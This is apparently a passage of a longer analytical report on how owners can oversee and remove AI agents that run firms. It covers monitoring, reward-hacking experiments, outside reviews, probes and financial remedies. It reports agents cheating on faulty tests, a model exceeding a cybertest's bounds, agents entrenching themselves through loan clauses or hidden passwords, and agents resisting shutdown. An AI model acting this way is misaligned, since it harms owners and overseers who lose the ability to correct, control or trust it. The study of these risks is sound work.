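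Anthropic has used its Claude models to check Claude's conduct. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

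The scan for web addresses didn't share Claude's blind spots, but the search found an incident only if both stages caught it. If each stage missed one in five of the incidents that reached it, the search would miss 36 in 100, compared with 20 in 100 for either stage alone. A second checker reduces misses only if it can flag cases the first one cleared.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers from the company's own models and includes Claude's review of that assessment. The review may catch errors, but it adds little independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

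### How cheating spreads between agents

In a firm with many agents, one agent's misconduct can change how the others behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which is unrelated to the manager of Andon Market.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Its instructions were not to bypass the tests or write special code for them, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for instance by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected wrong answer.

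Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could read their teammates' submitted code, which was labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Even in the first round, when the shared record was empty and agents had no example to copy, 33 percent of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Owners might get a similar result if they tell their agents that any payment the bank lets through is acceptable, although nobody has tested this.

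Companies often publicize a punishment to deter other employees, and a similar notice deterred some agents but not most. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied a cheat labeled as accepted. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized, 68 percent still copied it.

Vaid also tested an AI reviewer that ran on the same model as the agents it checked. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so copies of a model can be good at catching one another's cheating when the rule is explicit and the violation is visible in the code. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat cheated too. One likely reason is that the rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that honest code failed. Deleting rejected work from the shared record might prevent this, but Vaid did not test it.

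In larger experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and nothing carried an "accepted" label. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three rounds.

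The habit of cheating did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were still more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 percent, compared with 32 percent). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent. Owners may be able to limit such cheating by restarting their agents regularly.

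Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, although Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The percentages may not apply to purchasing or bookkeeping, because all the tasks involved programming and each contained a test that no honest agent could pass.

Auditors often look for the branch whose figures differ from the others. This technique would become less reliable if most of a firm's AI agents learned the same misconduct from one another. For example, if nine out of ten purchasing agents split payments to stay under a spending cap, the honest agent would stand out.

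### Whether agents report wrongdoing

Some agents do report problems. Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Mythos 5 has occasionally tried to tell a board or regulator about suspected fraud. Vaid also cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents told their group about a cheat but had no way to stop it.

However, reporting a broken test is easier than accusing a colleague, and the evidence from real incidents is less encouraging. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents whose bad behavior seems to have spread through a shared message board. So far there is no evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop it. The foundation suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the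 agents that knew most about the misconduct were also the least likely to object.

An agent may also recognize a problem and go along with it. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which an agent recognized that it should consult its owner before granting a stranger's request for file access, but granted it anyway.

Vaid's experiments provide more evidence about what happens after somebody speaks up. Vaid assigned agents to give the warnings, so the warnings are not evidence that agents would speak up unprompted. When no label showed that the cheat had been accepted, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. A second warning reduced cheating further. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

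Warnings that came after the system had accepted a cheat were much less effective, and 82 percent of agents still cheated. An honest agent's note made almost no difference when it was in the shared record rather than the chat. An owner who wants AI informers should therefore give them a channel that people and other agents read, and should delay approval to allow time for objections.

### What outside reviewers can establish

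An owner who doubts an agent could ask outsiders to assess the underlying model, though even specialists find this difficult. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Misalignment here means the pursuit of aims that people did not intend.

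Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

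This gives the owner of a small firm little reassurance. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe may still be able to buy an overpriced printing company, and the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Most owners will also have less information than the reviewers, who read Anthropic's internal version of the report. But an owner only needs to learn how the agent handles a particular business, not rule out every kind of misalignment.

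The review relied only on that internal report. METR later obtained much more non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

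Fuller access came with limits on what METR could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and give its overall conclusions, but readers could not check the reasoning behind them.

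They therefore have to trust METR, but SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they should not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants, which generally treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

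METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence that these ties have not made it timid. Anthropic's power to end METR's access is harder to dismiss as a concern, because a reviewer that expects to need a company's cooperation next year has a reason to avoid offending it now. Auditors who want to keep a client have the same problem, but the law requires many companies to have an auditor, whereas Anthropic could decide to do without METR.

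### Records that a human insider would not leave

An AI agent's messages and commands pass through software that can record all of them, which gives investigators an advantage they lack with a dishonest manager, who can make a deal over lunch.

The recording can fail, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both Anthropic's safety filters and the logging of suspicious exchanges on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. This lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access. The raw transcripts still existed, but nothing marked the ones that deserved attention.

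Records also help only if someone reads them. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for the outside review was useful even before METR had read anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company then extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents.

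Even a complete log may not show who is to blame. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They also believe that staff in most organizations use AI agents without approval, and owners can't inspect the logs of agents they don't know about. When owners do know about an agent, they should keep its logs where it can't edit them.

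### Running the decision again

Investigators can come close to replaying an AI agent's decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human executive. They could restore the printing company's agent to its state just before it bought the rival and tell it that a different model would manage the combined business. If it made the purchase in 30 of 40 ordinary reruns but only 12 of 40 with the added sentence, the prospect of running a larger company had probably influenced its decision. Vaid's experiments with labels similarly kept the code the same and changed only the information about it.

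A few reruns are not enough to reliably reproduce misconduct, because agents behave inconsistently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. At that rate, an investigator would need 13 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing the misconduct again. If it happened only once in 1,000 runs, the investigator would need about 3,000 reruns.

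Reruns also require a copy of everything the agent had read, and the developer must still offer the same version of the model. Investigators would have to simulate the emails from the rival's owners, and the agent might notice that they were simulated, as Mythos 5 often noticed that records were artificial.

### Looking inside the model

In Vaid's experiments, agents often wrote in their reasoning that they copied a teammate's cheat because the system had accepted it. But written reasoning can leave out the real cause, and Vaid considers the experiments that changed only the label stronger evidence. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so investigators have less to read.

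Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, which no court could do to an executive. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads this activity, on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's scale ran from 0, for a model working alone, to 1, for a model told it could cheat. The model averaged 0.49 when it saw a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without labels. This fits the idea that the label works as a kind of permission, but the margins of error overlapped (0.36 to 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.47).

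Researchers can easily produce examples of a model that has permission to cheat, because they can give it that permission. A probe for the wish to keep control would need reliable examples of a model that has that wish, which are much harder to obtain. Researchers can read every number in an open model, but as Rauba and colleagues note, working out what the numbers compute together is difficult.

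Most owners could not attempt this anyway, because they rent models whose internals only the developer can see. To learn why Luna had ordered so many candles, Andon Labs would have to ask Anthropic to investigate its own product.

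## Taking back cash and replacing the agent

Owners who cannot find out why an agent keeps expanding their firm can still take cash out of its control or replace the agent. Both remedies are older than AI, because human managers have also lawfully refused to pay out profits.

### Dividends the firm has to pay

Directors normally decide whether a company pays a dividend, and courts rarely overrule them. A famous exception is *Dodge v. Ford*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped the company's special dividends to pay for expansion, and the Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court ordered a dividend of about $19 million but let the expansion go ahead.

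Some countries give directors less choice over dividends. Chile, for example, requires listed companies to distribute at least 30 percent of their yearly profit unless the shareholders unanimously agree otherwise. If a firm made a profit of 100, its owners would receive at least 30. But an agent pursuing growth could spend an extra 50 on advertising, which would cut the profit to 50 and the required dividend to 15. A fixed dividend is harder to avoid, though the firm may struggle to pay it in a bad year.

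Managers can also promise a higher regular dividend. Jensen considers such promises weak because managers can cut the dividend later. Share prices tend to fall sharply after a cut, which hurts a manager who owns shares. An AI agent would have no reason to care about the lower price unless it made the agent more likely to be removed.

### Debt as a firmer promise

Debt is a stronger commitment, because lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court if it misses a payment. Suppose a firm with a yearly profit of 100 borrows 700 at 10 percent interest and immediately pays the 700 to its owners. It then owes 70 a year in interest, which leaves 30 for expansion. An agent that would have kept the whole 100 has lost most of its budget.

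If the firm makes the payments, they shrink the budget whatever the agent wants. The threat of bankruptcy only influences an agent that needs the firm to stay in business. An agent close to finishing its task might spend the 70 as well, so owners should have the bank collect the interest automatically.

Jensen's evidence comes mostly from share prices. When companies exchanged debt for their own common shares, the remaining shares rose by an average of 21.9 percent over two days. When companies did the reverse, their shares fell by 9.9 percent. Lower taxes explain part of this, because American companies can deduct interest from their taxable profit. But prices also rose when companies replaced common shares with preferred shares, which carry a fixed dividend and bring no tax saving. Investors may also have taken a company's willingness to borrow as a sign that its managers expected good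 profits, so the price changes are only indirect evidence that debt prevents waste.

Leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a whole company mostly with borrowed money, used debt more aggressively. Some had ten dollars of debt for every dollar of shareholders' money. Jensen reported in 1986 that very few had ended in bankruptcy, but he cautioned that a thorough test would need another recession. When one came in 1990, many of the later buyouts defaulted. Senior managers in these firms also often held 15 to 20 percent of the shares, which gave them a reason besides debt to avoid waste. An AI agent with no use for shares might have no reason other than debt.

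Debt suits a firm with steady profits and few good projects. If the profit in the example fell to 60, the firm could not pay its interest, and the owners might lose the business to its lenders. Debt also does little to discipline a firm that has no spare cash. Andon Market is losing money, so a loan would probably just make it fail sooner.

### When the agent arranges the loan

All of this assumes the owners receive the borrowed money. If the agent negotiates the loan and keeps the 700 in the firm, it has 730 to spend in the first year, after interest, instead of 100. Human managers have had the same opportunity. Jensen notes that share prices tended to fall when companies simply sold new debt, and he attributes this to the new cash under the managers' control.

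The agent could also negotiate terms that remove the discipline. Some loans let the borrower add unpaid interest to the debt. With such a loan, the agent could spend the full 100 every year, and the firm would owe about 1,816 after ten years.

A third possibility is a clause that lets the lender demand immediate repayment if the owners replace the agent. A lender might have an honest reason to want one, because it assessed the firm under its present management. Human boards have agreed to similar clauses, known as proxy puts, which apply when shareholders replace most of the directors. An agent could easily entrench itself with such a clause, because the owners could not afford to dismiss it unless the firm could find 700 at short notice.

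Owners can prevent most of this by negotiating the loan themselves, having the lender pay them directly, and requiring their signature for any further borrowing. They also have to watch for debts that don't look like loans, such as long equipment leases or money owed to suppliers.

### Takeovers

In a hostile takeover, the buyer makes its offer directly to the shareholders. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and would be worth 1,000 if it paid everything out. Its manager wastes 40 a year on expansion, so investors value it at 600. A buyer who offers 800 gives the shareholders 200 more than their shares are worth now, and can gain 200 for itself by dismissing the manager and stopping the waste.

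Jensen, in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, put the value of American takeovers, mergers and buyouts at about $180 billion a year in 1985 and 1986. *Tobin's q, agency costs and corporate control*, a dissertation on 704 takeovers between 1972 and 1987, found that the targets had lower market values relative to their assets than other firms in their industries, and that the gap widened before the takeover. This fits the idea that buyers look for badly run firms, although a firm can also lose value through bad luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that productivity fell in companies protected from takeovers is better evidence that the threat of takeover matters.

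A takeover of an AI-run firm depends on how well the buyer could run it without the agent. Suppose the best available replacement would earn 80 a year instead of 100 and pay it all out, making the firm worth 800. If changing the management cost 150 in lost sales and new software, the buyer could justify paying at most 650, only 50 above the current value, and legal and banking fees might take most of that 50. If the change cost more than 200, no bid would make sense, and the agent could go on wasting 40 a year.

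Takeovers are also irrelevant to today's AI-run firms, because Andon Labs and Skyfall can dismiss their own agents without help. Takeovers would matter if AI agents ran companies with thousands of small shareholders, none of whom found it worthwhile to organize a vote. Some of the buyers might then also be AI-run firms, and an agent that pursues growth may overpay for an acquisition.

### Dismissal on paper and in practice

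A board that dismisses a human chief executive may have to pay out the rest of a contract and a large severance package. If the executive holds many voting shares, the board may be unable to dismiss them. An AI agent has no employment contract or votes, and it can't sue for unfair dismissal. Its owners can revoke its passwords and payment permissions immediately.

Whoever removes the agent then has to run the firm. Andon Market has human clerks who could keep the shop open, and one of them already felt that he almost ran it. A digital business may have no human staff to take over. Stanciuc cites a report that workers at any business Skyfall bought would receive a "generous departure package". That may be good for the workers, but they would take their knowledge of the business with them.

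Removing an AI agent doesn't bring back the knowledge a firm has lost. *AI Debris* (2026) calls this loss "capability debris" and describes how the firm may be left short of skilled staff and unwritten know-how. People who stay can also lose their skills, because they no longer practice the routine work that would prepare them for an emergency.

The agent may also have reorganized the business around itself. When two of Steve's component agents kept passing a website update back and forth, Steve changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. This repair was sensible, but after a hundred like it, a human successor might not understand how the business works. Suppliers may have connected their ordering systems to the agent, and customers may have negotiated prices that only the agent has on record.

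*The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) gives some evidence that practical obstacles matter more than legal ones. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 of them. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of these. Where somebody could in principle have stopped an AI agent but did not, they usually lacked the technical capacity to do so. For economic harms in general, however, the missing element was usually legal or institutional. The incidents cover far more than AI-run firms, so the results are only suggestive for an owner.

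A firm can also lose its agent without warning. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few firms could have come to depend on it, but any firm that did would have had no manager for almost three weeks.

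### A successor with the same aims

The quickest replacement for an agent is usually another copy of the same model. This gets the firm running again, but if the model tends to expand, the new copy probably will too.

In their A-corp proposal, Arbel and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with its A-corp, so that replacing individual copies would not frustrate its goals as long as the A-corp survived and kept pursuing them. They present this as an advantage because the copies would have less reason to resist being switched off. It is also a drawback for an owner who wants different goals, because the A-corp would keep pursuing the same ones after the copies were replaced.

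Switching to a different model may not help either if the owners told the agent to grow the business as much as possible, because a competitor's model might follow that instruction just as literally. The owners should first correct the instruction and see whether the expansion stops. If it continues, the cause may be the agent's accumulated notes and files, which a fresh copy would inherit. A restart may also help, as it did against cheating in Vaid's experiments. Changing the model is the most disruptive remedy, so it makes most sense after the others have failed.

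### Receivers and dissolution

A sole owner can dismiss an agent without going to court. Shareholders who disagree with one another may be unable to, and creditors have no vote. Either group can ask a court to appoint a receiver, an independent person who takes control of a company's property. Courts typically do this when a company is insolvent, when its owners or directors are deadlocked, or when someone is likely to steal the assets.

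A receiver can sell the business, sue to recover money and instruct the bank to ignore the agent, all without the agent's cooperation. But the receiver is new to the business and may find that only the agent can identify the outstanding orders. The easiest course is then to leave it running under supervision, perhaps for months. An agent that has made itself hard to replace could therefore keep operating after a receiver is appointed, at least for a while.

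Dissolution ends the company. Once the assets are sold and the creditors are paid, the owners receive what remains, and the agent has no firm left in which to retain profit. But the owners lose any extra value the business had as a working whole. In the takeover example, the firm was worth 600 even with a wasteful agent in charge. If its equipment and stock would fetch only 400, the owners would do better to tolerate the waste than to close the firm.

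Judges dislike dissolving working companies, and heavy retention alone would seldom persuade them, because the firm would be solvent and its accounts in order.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Owners may lose control without any agent trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to humanity as a whole. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

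Inside a firm, too, a human manager who wants a pointless third warehouse needs accountants to find the money and staff to run the building. Some of them may object, tell the shareholders or resign. If AI agents do all these jobs, the warehouse can go ahead without any person's agreement.

Competition pushes firms in this direction. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to those that let AI decide faster. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a skill, and firms stop teaching it, because they expect AI to take over the work. Someone who expects AI to take over bookkeeping won't spend three years training for it, so an owner who wants to replace the agent will have fewer bookkeepers to hire. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before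 they compete with autonomous agents, so the first step may look harmless.

Kulveit and colleagues then extend the argument from firms to society. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favor it, and a government that gets its tax revenue from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures could reinforce one another until people could no longer command resources or influence events. The economy might be growing quickly during this time, which would make the change hard to notice.

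*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that people own the capital. If wages disappeared, the income would go to shareholders, who could have AI invest it for them without giving up ownership. The notes therefore predict that a few people would become extremely powerful, not that everybody would lose power. They guess that the chance of everybody losing power after developers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI is about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

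The point about capital is a good answer to the claim that competition forces people to give up ownership, but it is less convincing about control. Shareholders receive income only when the firm pays it out, so an agent that keeps all the profit in the firm leaves them with a claim they may find difficult to enforce, even if the agent owns nothing. Such an agent would presumably count as misaligned in the notes' terms, and the notes do accept that the danger is more plausible with moderately misaligned AI.

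According to the notes, handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be good, since people are often selfish or incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a related distinction between controlling AI systems and controlling the things people care about. An owner who cares only about income may be content not to understand the agent's decisions, as long as the money arrives and the owner could act if it stopped.

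Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, even though people have often organized to resist new technologies. This is a fair criticism of a forecast for whole societies, where millions of people who lost their jobs would have a strong reason to act. It applies less to shareholders, who may be profiting from the change and have no reason to object until they want to replace the agent.

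Arbel and colleagues reply that people can still vote to tax A-corps, redistribute the money and keep AI out of critical sectors. This is true today, but Kulveit and colleagues claim that governments would become less responsive to voters, so the reply partly assumes what they dispute.

None of this has happened yet on the scale that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The part about owners is the best supported, because it depends only on familiar processes such as staff leaving and skills fading.

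### Resistance and reluctance

Owners may keep an agent they dislike because it resists removal, or because they have decided that removing it costs too much. An agent that resists might hide a spare password, mislead the board about a possible successor or copy itself to another server. *The shutdown problem* adds promises and threats. These acts call for an immediate response, such as cutting off the agent's access and checking every account it could have used.

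Owners who are reluctant to replace the agent are within their rights, and they may be correct. In the takeover example, the owners get 60 a year with the current agent and would get 80 with a replacement. If the change costs 150, they need seven and a half years to recover it. Owners who plan to sell the business in five years would be sensible to keep the agent. But they might make the same decision each year while the cost of replacement kept rising, until they could no longer afford it.

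*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an AI-run process can persist because of ordinary design and organizational choices, even if the AI has no desire to preserve itself. An agent might sign a long software contract to entrench itself or just to get a good price. Owners can ask whether the agent considered an alternative that would have been easier to leave, and how much more it would have cost. They have grounds for suspicion if the agent repeatedly chose options that tied the firm to it when similar ones were available at the same price.

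In either case, the owners should also reduce the cost of replacing the agent. Persuading them to be more willing to replace it would not help if they are right that they can't afford to.

### Keeping removal possible

| Preparation | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| A person who can run the firm | Wages for work the agent could do more cheaply | The person has to ask the agent how to do routine jobs |
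| A second agent on another developer's model | A second subscription and regular trials | It works only with the first agent's notes or software |
| Cash outside the agent's reach | Less money for investment | The reserve would not cover the handover, or the agent can draw on it |
| Fixed payout dates | The firm may miss a good project | The agent borrows to make the payment, or keeps asking for a delay |
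| Rehearsed handovers | Slower service and more mistakes for a few days | The owners keep postponing them, or payments continue after they have revoked the agent's access |

The human replacement needs regular practice. A former manager who last dealt with suppliers three years ago may know the business in theory but not the current prices. The firm could have that person permanently run a small part of it, such as one product line.

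A second agent avoids some of this cost, but only if the firm's records are in a form it can use. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that armed forces convert every model's outputs into a common format and keep critical limits outside the supplier's prompts and filters. A bookshop could do the same by keeping its orders in a standard database and its spending limits at the bank. The shop should also repeat the trials, because a developer may change the second model without the owner noticing. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, warns that a model whose performance has declined still answers on time and in the expected format, so checking that it is running will not reveal the decline.

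The cash reserve should cover the firm's bills for as long as a handover takes. If the bills come to 20 a month and a handover takes three months, the owners need 60 in an account that the agent cannot use. Payout dates work best when the bank transfers the money without needing the agent's approval.

Rehearsals would show whether the other preparations work. The owners could suspend the agent for two days each quarter, on dates it does not choose, and have the replacement take orders and pay suppliers. The replacement should not use a manual that the agent wrote the day before. British financial firms have to set a limit on how long an important service may be disrupted and show that they can stay within it. Shelby notes that this applies to services that depend on AI. A gift shop has no such duty, but its owners could set a similar limit, such as being able to reopen within three days.

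Suppose these preparations cut the cost of replacing the agent from 150 to 30, and the owners expect a 5 percent chance each year of having to replace it. The expected saving is 6 a year, so the preparations are worth buying if they cost less than 6 a year. They might be worth much more if the agent values control, because a credible threat of removal could persuade it to pay larger dividends, as in the earlier retention illustration. Owners who don't know what their agent wants should count only on the expected saving.

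Even cheap preparations are easy to cut, because a rival that trained no human replacement and held no rehearsals would have lower costs in every year that its agent behaved well.
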